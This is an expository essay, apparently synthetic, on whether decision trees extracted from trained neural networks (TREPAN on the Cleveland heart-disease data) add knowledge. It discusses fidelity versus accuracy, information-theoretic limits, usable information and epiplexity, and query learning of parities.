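# Whether a trained neural network adds knowledge beyond its training data when rules are extracted from it

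## Learning rules from a network instead of from the data

Rule extraction produces a readable model, such as a decision tree or a set of if-then rules, that imitates a trained model people cannot read, usually a neural network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates its start to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant used a neural network as the knowledge base of an expert system and needed a way to explain the system's conclusions. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a trained network. They tried it on four data sets in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

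One of the four datasets holds the records of 303 heart patients from Cleveland. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* page lists 13 features for each patient, and the usual task is to predict which patients have heart disease. Craven and Shavlik trained a network on these records and then grew a tree from the network's predictions. This tree classified unseen patients more accurately than a tree grown from the records. The improvement needs an explanation, because the network was trained only on those patients and a tree-growing algorithm can use the same records directly.

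### How a tree and a network use the same patients

A decision tree sorts a case by a series of tests. The test at the top might be whether a patient's cholesterol is above 200. The answer sends the patient down one branch or the other, to a further test, and so on until the patient reaches a leaf, which carries a verdict: disease or no disease. In direct learning, which means fitting the readable model to the original labelled data with no trained model in between, an algorithm builds this structure from the top down. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes how C4.5, one of the two most widely used tree learners of the time, goes about it. For a set of patients $S$ in which a share $p_j$ belongs to class $j$, the algorithm computes the information needed to identify a patient's class:

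$$\text{info}(S) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

This is one bit when half the patients are ill and half are well, and zero when all are alike. A test $T$ divides $S$ into subsets $S_i$, and C4.5 in its basic form picks the test with the largest gain:

$$\text{gain}(T) = \text{info}(S) - \sum_i \frac{|S_i|}{|S|}\,\text{info}(S_i)$$

It then repeats the procedure inside each subset. The method is greedy, meaning that it picks the test that looks best at each step and never reconsiders. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two measurements is high. Neither measurement alone separates the ill from the well, so a greedy learner may pass over both, even though the two tests together would separate them.

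Each test in a decision tree also leaves fewer patients for choosing the tests below it. Craven and Shavlik used ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out a tenth of the patients for evaluation in each round and leaves about 273 to learn from. If every test split its patients evenly, each test on the second level would be based on about 136 patients, each on the fourth level on 34, and each leaf below them on 17. Craven argues that tests near the bottom of a tree are often badly chosen for this reason. C4.5 prunes weak branches afterwards, which guards against reading too much into a handful of cases but doesn't provide more patients for choosing the tests.

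A neural network never divides its data up in this way. It consists of layers of simple units, and each unit adds up the activations $a_j$ of the units below it, multiplied by adjustable weights, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_j w_{ij}a_j + \theta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is an adjustable offset. Training nudges all the weights and offsets, over and over, in whatever direction reduces the error on the training patients. Every patient therefore has some pull on the weights that decide about every other patient, and several weak signs can add up to a verdict that no single one of them would justify. The price is legibility. A typical network of the 1990s already had hundreds or thousands of such numbers, and a medically meaningful feature might correspond to no one unit but to a pattern across many.

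### Asking the network, or reading it

TREPAN uses the network only as an oracle, a source of labels for inputs. The algorithm first replaces the patients' recorded diagnoses with the network's own classifications. Then, wherever a branch has too few patients, it generates synthetic inputs. At a branch that only men with cholesterol above 200 can reach, it creates more men with cholesterol above 200, filling in their other features at random in roughly the proportions found in the training data, and has the network label them. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases before the algorithm could choose a test, so a branch with 34 real patients would get at least 966 synthetic ones. This gives the tree plenty of labels at every level, but the labels may be wrong, since the network that supplies them still learned from the same 273 people.

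Methods that learn rules from a network are called pedagogical. They treat rule extraction as an ordinary learning task whose target is the network. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits the idea to a 1994 paper by Craven and Shavlik and the name to a 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues. The alternative, which the survey called decompositional, is to examine the network's weights.

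A small example from Craven's thesis shows how weight-reading works. A network has five yes-or-no inputs, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a single output unit that switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. If the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off, the sum is at least 10, whatever the values of the third and fourth inputs. So "first and second and not fifth" is a valid rule. Together with two similar rules, it fully describes the network. Someone without access to the weights could find the same three rules by trying all 32 combinations of inputs and recording the outputs. With 13 features, several of them continuous, trying every combination is impossible, so an output-based method has to sample.

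For a network with hidden layers, a weight-based method typically produces rules for each unit in terms of the units that feed into it, then chains the rules together. This works only to the extent that each unit is close to fully on or fully off, and hidden units often use intermediate values. The advantage is that the method shows the intermediate steps of the computation, whereas labels give only the end result.

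Researchers use the terminology somewhat inconsistently. Craven uses the terms "global" and "local", which *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a systematic review, equates with "pedagogical" and "decompositional". But Zhou classifies a technique by Sebastian Thrun as pedagogical because its rules relate inputs directly to outputs, even though it propagates ranges of activation through the network's weights. For the question of what a network can add, the distinction that matters is between methods that need only the network's outputs and methods that need its weights.

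### The sceptic's argument and Craven's reply

A sceptic would argue that training is a computation on the data, so any regularity in the network came from the records of the 303 patients. The labels the network gives to imaginary patients are guesses, and even a million of them add no evidence about heart disease beyond what the records contain. They may be worse evidence than the records, because the tree will copy the network's mistakes along with its successes, and some of the imaginary patients may have combinations of features that no living person has. The sceptic concludes that anyone who wants readable rules should learn them from the records.

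Craven raises a version of this himself when he asks why anyone would use a neural network if people need to understand the model. He answers that networks have a more suitable inductive bias for some problems. Any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many rules, and inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method select some of these rules over others that fit equally well. No bias is best for every problem. Part of a method's bias comes from what it can express. For example, a network with no hidden units can only draw straight boundaries between classes. The rest comes from the order in which the method tries hypotheses, since most learners start with simple ones and move to complicated ones as the data require.

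The sceptic's argument has a gap, because a trained network's contents depend partly on assumptions about how to generalise from seen cases to unseen ones. Those assumptions come from the people who designed the learning method, not from the data. If they suit heart disease better than a greedy tree learner's assumptions do, the network will generalise better from the same patients. A tree trained on the network's labels can then gain some of this benefit, provided that a tree of reasonable size can represent what the network computes.

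Early comparisons left it unclear how often networks have that advantage. In *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, which Craven cites, Shavlik, Mooney and Towell compared three methods on five real data sets. Backpropagation, the standard way of training a network, was slightly more accurate overall than either ID3 (the predecessor of C4.5) or the perceptron (the simplest kind of network). An earlier paper, *An Experimental Comparison of Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Algorithms*, had found the three about equally accurate on new examples. In *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, Shavlik (1994) conceded that such studies had given inconsistent results and claimed only that networks were at least comparable to trees.

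Shavlik reports a more relevant result, by Geoffrey Towell, in the same article. Towell started with a set of approximately correct handwritten rules and improved it in two separate ways, one purely symbolic and the other by building the rules into a network, training it and extracting rules again. The extracted rules were better than the symbolically improved ones. Both kinds can be written in the same form, so the two methods were searching the same possible rule sets, and the advantage must have come from the way the network searched. Shavlik thinks adjusting continuous weights is a better way to search on real-world problems than trying out discrete rules, though he allows that the results may be specific to the problems Towell chose. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, however, Setiono and Liu found their extracted rules only comparable to decision trees in accuracy.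 Craven's reply therefore establishes that learning rules from a network can work better than learning them directly from the data, but whether it does has to be checked for each problem. Zhou recommends using another learning method where it is more accurate than the network.

### What "adding knowledge" might mean

Some of the disagreement is about what "adding knowledge" means. In the strongest sense, it means supplying a new fact about the world. If none of the 303 patients was a young woman with a particular heart rhythm, the network contains no observation of such a patient, however confidently it labels one. Sceptics are right that a network can't add knowledge in this sense, and information theory gives an exact statement of the limit.

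A network might instead generalise better from the same facts. Two doctors can read the same 303 files and form different rules of thumb, one of which works better for the next hundred patients. The doctor with the better rule could teach the other something, even though neither had seen an extra patient. Craven's reply answers the objection in this sense, and it can be tested by comparing the extracted tree with a directly learned one on patients whose files played no part in producing either tree.

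In the most modest sense, extracting rules adds knowledge by putting the network's generalisation into a readable form without changing it. A network may already predict well even though nobody can say what it relies on. A tree that makes the same predictions lets a cardiologist check them, object to them, or notice a relationship worth following up. Craven lists discovery among the reasons for wanting readable models, by which he means finding features and relationships in the training data whose importance nobody had recognised. People learn something by finding them, even though the data already contained them, just as they can learn from a proof whose premises they already accepted.

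### Accuracy, fidelity and the bound between them

Testing these claims requires two measures. Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that a model labels correctly, and fidelity is the share on which the extracted model agrees with the model it imitates. Here the network is the teacher and the tree is the student. For a case $x$, $h(x)$ is the true label, $f_T(x)$ is the teacher's label and $f_S(x)$ is the student's. Zhou defines fidelity as the probability that $f_S(x) = f_T(x)$, and the student's accuracy as the probability that $f_S(x) = h(x)$.

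A simple bound follows. Whenever the student is wrong, either the teacher is wrong too or the student has departed from the teacher, because a student that agrees with a correct teacher is correct. Hence

$$P(f_S \neq h) \;\le\; P(f_T \neq h) + P(f_S \neq f_T)$$

The student's error rate is at most the teacher's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. This bound holds only when all three rates are for the same population of cases, so a tree's agreement with its network on artificial patients does not limit its error on real ones.

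On the heart data, Craven and Shavlik report 84.5% accuracy for the network and 94.1% fidelity for the tree extracted from it. Since the tree disagreed with the network on only 5.9% of cases, its accuracy was at least 78.6%. C4.5 reached 71.0% by learning directly from the data, so the extracted tree had to be more accurate.

The tree's actual accuracy was 81.8%, above the minimum, because the minimum is calculated as if the tree were wrong in every disagreement. With only two classes, the tree is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong answer from the network. The published percentages correspond to about 47 errors by the network among the 303 patients, 55 by the tree, and 18 patients on whom the two disagreed. The tree therefore spoiled a correct answer about 13 times and corrected a wrong one about 5 times. Extracted rules that correct more answers than they spoil are more accurate than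 the network, and Zhou lists several studies that report this result.

Such a student cannot also be perfectly faithful, because at 100% fidelity its accuracy equals the network's. This is the case with the weight-based method of *NN2Rules* (2022), whose rules give the same answer as the network on every input. Otherwise, for each case the network gets wrong, the student either loses accuracy by copying the mistake or loses fidelity by correcting it. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and thinks that researchers had confused two projects. Those who use a network to obtain accurate, readable rules should ignore fidelity, while those who want to find out how a particular network works should ignore accuracy. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, makes the same point about more recent work in explainable AI. A tree that outperforms the network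 is a problem for someone who means to keep using the network, because the tree may hide faults that the person needs to know about.

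## What information theory allows a network to add

The sceptic objected that training is only a computation on the records. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, formalises this objection. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ between two unknowns is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. By this theorem, the result of a computation on observations never has more mutual information with their source than the observations had.

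### The ceiling on a network's answers

Let $W$ be the true law, here the unknown relation between a patient's features and the chance of heart disease. Let $D$ be the patients' records, $Z$ the network trained on them, and $A$ its answers to any number of queries. In the simplest case these form a chain:

$$W \to D \to Z \to A$$

Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. Someone who holds the records therefore learns nothing more about the law by looking at the network, or in symbols $I(W;Z \mid D) = 0$. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, derive the inequality from this condition in a few lines. The information about the law in the records and the network together splits up in two ways:

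$$I(W;D,Z) = I(W;D) + I(W;Z\mid D) = I(W;Z) + I(W;D\mid Z)$$

Since $I(W;Z \mid D)$ is zero and mutual information is never negative,

$$I(W;Z) = I(W;D) - I(W;D\mid Z) \le I(W;D)$$

Applying the same argument to the next step gives $I(W;A) \le I(W;Z)$, so the answers carry no more information about the law than the records did. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that a computation that only renames outcomes preserves mutual information, while one that merges them can reduce it. A network merges outcomes when it answers "disease" for two quite different patients.

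TREPAN departs slightly from the chain because it uses the records as well as the network to generate its queries. The ceiling still holds, since the answers depend only on the records and some random numbers, which carry no information about heart disease. Therefore $I(W;D,A) = I(W;D)$, which means that someone who has the records gains no Shannon information about the law by adding the answers.

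The 303 Cleveland patients give a sense of scale. Take their features as known, so that the only news is in the 303 yes-or-no diagnoses, which have $2^{303}$ possible combinations. With the random seed fixed, the whole procedure turns each combination into one network and one list of a million labels. A million yes-or-no labels could form $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different lists, but at most $2^{303}$ of them can ever appear. If $X$ stands for the features and $Y$ for the diagnoses, then

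$$I(Y;A\mid X) \le H(Y\mid X) \le 303 \text{ bits}$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about the diagnoses before anyone sees them. The million labels therefore carry at most 303 bits drawn from the diagnoses. They tell us less than that about the law if chance plays any part in who falls ill, because some of the bits then record only which of two similar patients was unlucky.

A similar result holds for Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine an unknown parameter $\theta$. In *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) consider a real sample $X$ and a synthetic sample $S$ drawn from a distribution that depends only on $X$. The likelihood of both together is $c \cdot L_X(\theta)$, where $L_X$ is the likelihood of the real sample and $c$ does not involve $\theta$. Taking logarithms and differentiating removes $c$, so $I_{X,S}(\theta)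 = I_X(\theta)$. Their main example is the bootstrap, which redraws cases from an existing sample, and redrawing more cases does not make an estimate more precise.

The same caution applies to an extracted tree. When TREPAN adds artificial cases to a branch of 34 patients to bring the total to 1,000, a standard error computed as if all 1,000 were patients is about 5.4 times too small.

### Where outside knowledge enters

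The derivation assumes that nothing except the records connects the training to the law. Li and colleagues deal with exceptions by adding an outside signal $S$, which raises the ceiling:

$$I(W;Z) \le I(W;D) + I(W;S\mid D)$$

The extra term is whatever the signal reveals about the law that the records do not. It can enter a network by several routes:

- Designers who know the subject can build their knowledge into the architecture or the starting weights. Towell did this when he turned approximately correct handwritten rules into a network.
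- They can also put it into the training examples. Dale and colleagues mention rotating images, so that a classifier does not tie "sky" to the top of the picture, and using physics to generate examples for reconstructing MRI scans.
- Someone may tune the settings on further data, for example by choosing the number of hidden units that works best on another hospital's patients. Those patients have then influenced the network and belong in $D$. Tuning on a held-back part of the same 303 records adds nothing.
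- The network may have learned from other data beforehand, as a pretrained teacher has. A language model asked about heart disease may have read cardiology textbooks.
- Training may involve a simulator, the rules of a game that the network plays against itself, or a program that checks its answers. Li and colleagues count compilers and proof checkers here.
- People may review the outputs and pass on their judgement.

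Li and colleagues also list fixed teacher models among the outside signals. Under their formula, a teacher adds information only if it has learned something from a source other than the student's training data. A network trained on the same 303 records as the tree therefore contributes $I(W;S \mid D) = 0$, however stable its answers are.

Craven replies to the sceptic that a network may have a more suitable inductive bias. A general preference for, say, smooth boundaries was not chosen with heart disease in mind, so it carries no bits about heart disease and doesn't raise the ceiling, $I(W;D)$. But that ceiling is the information available to an ideal reasoner, who knows in advance how probable each possible law is and can work out every consequence of the data. Real learners fall short of it, and a greedy tree learner may fall far short. A network whose bias suits the problem uses more of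 the information in the records, so it can provide the benefit Craven describes without exceeding the ceiling.

### Information that a limited learner can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the gap between ideal and real learners with intercepted messages. By Shannon's measure, a message encrypted with a known public key tells an enemy as much as the plain text, because unlimited computation would break the cipher. To any actual reader the encrypted message is nearly useless. They therefore define information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that a learner is able to use. Each rule $f$ turns an input $x$ into a probability $f[x](y)$ for every outcome $y$, and the family must allow the learner to ignore the input. The uncertainty that remains is the smallest average loss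 that any rule in the family achieves:

$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information is the reduction in this loss that comes from seeing the input, where $\varnothing$ stands for having no input:

$$I_\mathcal{V}(X\to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y\mid X)$$

If the family contains every possible rule, this quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. If the family contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, the quantity is proportional to the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

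Processing can increase usable information. In the earlier example, a disease occurs when exactly one of two measurements is high. Suppose that each is high in half the patients, independently of the other, and let $\mathcal{V}$ be the decision trees with a single test. Whichever measurement the tree tests, half of the patients on each branch are ill, so the usable information is zero, although the two measurements together determine the disease. Replacing one measurement with a computed feature that is 1 when exactly one of the original two is high allows a single test to predict the disease perfectly. The usable information rises from zero to one bit, although the computation added no information in Shannon's sense. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message likewise increases the information its reader can use, and that extracting features from pixels increases the information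 a simple image classifier can use.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied the data processing inequality to the representations inside language models. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) describes the result as showing that, under mild conditions, such a representation contains exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence. Shannon's measure therefore gives no reason to prefer the representation to the raw input. Usable information can give one, because it depends on which predictor is extracting the information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a linear predictor, which may get little from a representation that holds the answer in a highly nonlinear form.

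The definition does less to explain why a network's labels might improve a tree. A tree with two levels of tests can already represent the "exactly one" rule, so the usable information for this larger family of trees was one bit from the start. A greedy learner may still miss the rule, but $H_\mathcal{V}$ is defined by the best rule in the family, however hard that rule is to find. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, that the definition limits the time for using a predictor but not the time for finding one. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* comes closer to the tree learner's difficulty by measuring what an agent can extract from limited data. That quantity does not obey the data processing inequality either.

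Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information from a sample, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. For 303 patients, the guarantee is weak. If all predicted probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, one of the two terms in their error bound alone is about 0.93 bits at 90% confidence, while a yes-or-no diagnosis can contain at most one bit of information. The actual error would usually be much smaller than this worst case.

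### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues start from a puzzle about AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from the rules and a short training algorithm. By Shannon's measure the megabytes in its weights contain almost no information, since a short program generates them. Their solution is to set a time limit $T$ and look for the program $P$ that gives the shortest description of the data $X$ within that limit. The description includes both the program, of length $|P|$, and the bits needed to record the data with its help:

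$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log 1/P(X)]\right\}$$

Epiplexity, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the length of the best program. It measures the structure that a learner with time limit $T$ can find. Time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log 1/P^*(X)]$, measures the information that remains unpredictable to that learner. A string of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can describe it as random. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Data with high epiplexity contain regularities that take a long program to capture.

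Finzi and colleagues prove that computation can create random information in this sense. A pseudorandom generator stretches $k$ random bits into $n$ bits that no reasonably fast test can tell from coin flips. To a fast observer, the time-bounded entropy rises by nearly $n - k$ bits, though the Shannon entropy is still $k$. The epiplexity stays close to constant, so the output has almost no structure to learn. They prove less about structure. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. Finzi and colleagues call this a very modest amount, and their proof produces no example. They think a program's output can probably have far more epiplexity than the program's length would suggest, but they do not prove it.

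The evidence for that claim comes from experiments. In one, researchers trained language models to predict, from the starting state of a row of 64 cells, each on or off, how the row would look after 48 updates under a fixed rule. The rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 perfectly and learned nothing under rule 30. Under rule 54, whose program is practically the same length, they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. A further experiment with rule 54 suggests why. Models without enough computation to run the rule step by step had to learn shortcuts, probably including the moving patterns that the rule produces and how they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. A learner with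 limited computation may therefore need to know more than the rule itself to predict its results.

How much of this is new depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) observes that a market simulator can teach a risk model about crises, but that the epiplexity of its output can fall sharply once the learner has the simulator's code. Anyone with the 303 records, the training program and the random seed is in a similar position, because they can rerun the training and get the same network. Having the network saves them computation, and well-chosen queries can do the same. The saving is small here because such a network takes little computation to train. The greedy tree learner struggles because it searches poorly through few cases, and more computing time alone would not fix that.

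Measuring epiplexity exactly would require a search over all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it from the training of neural networks. Their simpler estimate, which they concede is not rigorous, is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. This area is large when the loss improves substantially over a long stretch of training. The stricter method trains a student on samples from a teacher and adds up, at each step, how far the teacher's predictions diverge from the student's. Another sample takes almost no bits to transmit where the two already agree, however random it looks. A million labels may therefore convey very little to a student that could have predicted most of them. The stricter method is typically two to ten times slower, although *Requential Coding* (2026) puts its arithmetic at only 2.33 times that of ordinary training when teacher and student share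 an architecture. The simpler estimates are usually several times larger, but they rank data sets similarly.

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. They trained models on chess games written either as moves followed by the final board or as the board followed by the moves. The board-first order had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were better at judging positions but no better at solving puzzles.

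Hongmin Li's *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) compares two artificial data sets, one with rich background patterns and few clues to the task, the other with simple patterns and many clues. A proxy for learned structure ranked the data set with the rich background higher in all three training runs, but in two of them the other data set gave higher accuracy on the task after the background changed. The proxy was essentially the model's validation loss, which Finzi and colleagues distinguish from epiplexity, so the experiment does not test their measure directly. The same reasoning still applies to any measure of total structure, because a learner can absorb a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task.

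Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, call the link between epiplexity and generalisation "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026). They trained one model on each of five kinds of text and found that estimated epiplexity correlated with average accuracy on seven other tasks ($r = 0.88$, $p = 0.05$), though five data points are limited evidence for such a claim. When they used epiplexity to choose training data for a larger model, average accuracy was 43.3%, against 42.8% for the best existing method and 42.2% with no selection.

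## What learning theory says about choosing which questions to ask

An algorithm that learns from the 303 Cleveland records is limited to the patients in them. It can't find out whether patient 17 would still have had heart disease with lower cholesterol, because nobody examined such a patient. An algorithm that extracts rules from a trained network can have the network label that imaginary patient. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, used this ability in an early rule-extraction method, which they found more efficient than the existing search-based methods. Learning theory, the study of how many examples and how much computation a learner needs, helps to measure how much a learner gains by choosing its questions.

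### Membership queries and random examples

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compared several kinds of question a learner can ask about an unknown set of inputs. In a membership query, the learner picks an input and an oracle answers yes or no to whether it belongs to the set. The learner doesn't choose the input when it uses a source of random examples, which draws one from a fixed distribution and returns it with its label.

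One of her illustrations is poker, where the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. A learner with membership queries can change one card in a pair and see whether the winner changes, while a learner with random examples has to wait for two pairs that differ by only one card.

Angluin also considers equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and receives either a yes or a counterexample. Her method for one family of rules uses both kinds of query. Suppose that a disease occurs whenever a patient has all the signs in any one of $m$ combinations, and that the absence of a sign never counts towards the disease. Each counterexample supplies an ill patient whom the current rule misses. The learner deletes one of the patient's signs at a time and asks whether the patient is still ill, restoring the sign if the answer is no. Once the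 learner has tried every sign, those that remain form exactly one of the combinations. With $n$ possible signs, learning the whole rule takes at most $mn$ membership queries and $m+1$ equivalence queries. Angluin proved that without the counterexamples, some rules of this kind require exponentially many queries.

Choosing the questions doesn't always help. If a disease occurs only with one exact combination of 30 yes-or-no features, each "no" eliminates a single combination, and the learner may need $2^{30}-1$ queries, over a billion. Random examples are enough for a more modest goal that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned rule must disagree with the true one on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases drawn from the same distribution as the examples. If the disease-causing combination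 never appears in a large sample, the learner can ignore it, because it is probably rare.

### Three bits out of thirty

Queries help most when a label depends on several features jointly and on none of them separately. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes a light bulb and $n$ switches, $k$ of which are connected to it. Flipping any connected switch changes whether the bulb is on. The bulb therefore shows the parity of the $k$ connected switches, which is whether an odd or an even number of them are up. Suppose there are 30 switches, three of them connected, and each example shows a random setting of all 30 and whether the bulb is on.

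Someone who can operate the switches needs 31 queries. They first record the bulb's state for an arbitrary setting. In each of the other 30 queries, they flip one switch from that setting, and exactly three of these flips change the bulb. The same procedure takes $n+1$ queries for $n$ switches, however many are connected.

Someone who has only the random examples must choose among $\binom{30}{3} = 4{,}060$ possible triples, with no sign of when a guess is close. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the parity of a wrong set of switches has zero correlation with the bulb, even if the set includes two of the right three. Still, 20 examples are almost always enough to identify the right triple. A wrong triple agrees with the bulb half the time, so the expected number of wrong triples that fit all 20 is $4{,}059/2^{20}$, or about 0.004. A computer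 can check all 4,060 triples against 20 examples almost instantly. If the labels contain no errors, larger problems can be solved faster by treating each example as a linear equation and using Gaussian elimination, which takes about $n$ examples and $n^3$ steps for $n$ switches.

A greedy tree learner fails here, although a perfect tree needs only three levels of tests and eight leaves. All 30 possible first tests have zero gain. Even if the learner picks a connected switch by luck, the other two still have zero gain. The third connected switch predicts the bulb only after a branch has tested the other two. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) proved in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* that to learn such functions, greedy trees need a number of examples exponential in the number of features. A tree fitted by exhaustive optimisation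 needs a number proportional only to the logarithm of the number of features. The result for greedy trees holds even when the labels contain no noise, and it also covers random forests (large collections of greedy trees that vote).

They also identified almost exactly which functions the greedy learner fails on. With features coded as $+1$ and $-1$, it fails on the product $x_1x_2x_3$, which is a parity, but generally not on $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have an effect on their own that leads the learner to the interaction. If the effect of $x_1$ has a small size $\alpha$, the number of examples required grows at least as fast as $1/\alpha^2$, up to an exponential limit. The proofs assume that features are independent and evenly balanced, which Tan and colleagues concede is unlikely to be true of any real data set.

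Their theorem implies a problem for rule extraction methods such as TREPAN, which draws its synthetic inputs at random and chooses tests by their gain. If a network had learned the parity perfectly and the synthetic inputs were independent and balanced, a million labels would only establish more precisely that every single-feature test has zero gain. TREPAN can also use tests that combine several features, but it builds these up step by step, and any test on only one or two of the connected switches also has zero gain. The 31 queries succeed because each later query differs from the first in one chosen respect. Unlimited labels therefore help less than they appear to, unless the algorithm also asks informative questions.

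### Who found the three bits

If the oracle is the actual bulb, every answer is a new observation of the world. A network used as the oracle must first be trained on examples, so the 31 queries only retrieve what it learned in training.

Barak and colleagues studied that training with 15 network configurations on parities of two, three or four bits among 10, 20 or 30, which includes the present example. They used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and drew a new batch for every step. In every setting, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps for a suitable learning rate. The typical run showed no improvement for a long time and then improved abruptly.

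Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think the network does not find the right bits by chance. None of a million runs succeeded near the start, whereas random search would have produced some early successes. The weights also moved steadily in the right direction while the accuracy stayed flat. In the simple case they analyse mathematically, the average adjustment to a weight differs slightly in size between relevant and irrelevant bits. This difference, which they call the Fourier gap, is on the order of $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, or about 1/30 here. Detecting a difference this small takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples, or about 900 here, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, later proved that a variant of gradient descent can learn parities from about that many examples.

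So the network needs far more examples than the 20 or so that identify the triple, and it does its own search through them. Edelman and colleagues derived a lower bound on the cost. Let $r$ be the number of weights, $T$ the number of training steps, $m$ the number of examples and $p$ the probability that a run succeeds. Up to logarithmic factors, and assuming slightly noisy gradients, learning every parity of $k$ bits requires

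$$r \cdot T \cdot m \;\gtrsim\; \frac{p}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

For three bits among 30, the right-hand side is at most 2,030, which any ordinary training run exceeds. For ten bits among 300, it is about $7 \times 10^{17}$ when success is nearly certain. It would still take only 301 queries to an oracle to identify that larger parity, but someone would first have to build the oracle.

The bound allows more of one resource to make up for less of another. In about 200,000 training runs, Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks learned from fewer examples. They explain this as a parallel search, in which a few of the many randomly initialised units happen to start where the relevant bits are easier to find. With small training sets, some networks first memorised their examples and only much later began to label new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking.

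Networks can learn some functions that greedy trees cannot learn efficiently, which supports Craven's argument about inductive bias. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a two-layer network can learn the parity of two bits from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features, whereas a greedy tree needs exponentially many. This advantage depends on how the network is trained. Very wide networks trained in very small steps, on only as many examples as a fixed multiple of the number of features, fail on the same functions as greedy trees. If a further conjecture is true, networks do better than greedy trees on all the functions that the trees cannot learn efficiently, but worse on the rest. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found that transformers, the architecture behind language models, coped better with noisy parities than plain layered networks did but struggled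 with long ones, while the plain networks kept improving with more data. His transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

In the noiseless example, a direct search of the training data finds everything the network would provide and takes less computation. The network is more useful when labels contain errors, because Gaussian elimination then fails. Barak and colleagues trained a network on a parity of three bits among 50 with 49% of the labels flipped at random, and it still learned the correct rule, so its answers were much more accurate than its training labels. The examples already contained the pattern, but someone working from them directly would have to average over thousands to see it. Training has already done that averaging, so someone with the network could find the three bits in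 51 queries.

### Learning trees with and without queries

Parity is an extreme case of a more general problem, which is learning any function that a decision tree of size $s$ can compute from $n$ yes-or-no features. In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler gave an algorithm that does this from random examples in time $n^{O(\log s)}$. With 30 features, and ignoring constants, that is 27,000 steps for a tree with 8 leaves but about $6 \times 10^{14}$ for one with 1,024. The tree the algorithm returns can be far larger than necessary. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) report in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that nobody had since improved on its tree sizes when learning from random examples.

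Membership queries make the problem much easier. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) recounts that Kushilevitz and Mansour used them in 1993 to learn small trees in polynomial time when all inputs are equally likely, though their algorithm returns a polynomial rather than a tree. Bshouty's algorithm of the same year uses membership and equivalence queries and works for any distribution, but it returns a three-layer formula of ANDs and ORs. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (2021) presents a query algorithm that returns a tree of size $s$ in time $\text{poly}(n)\cdot s^{O(\log\log s)}$, again for equally likely inputs. Random examples alone are unlikely to match this, since any method that relies only on statistical averages over examples needs time $n^{\Omega(\log s)}$.

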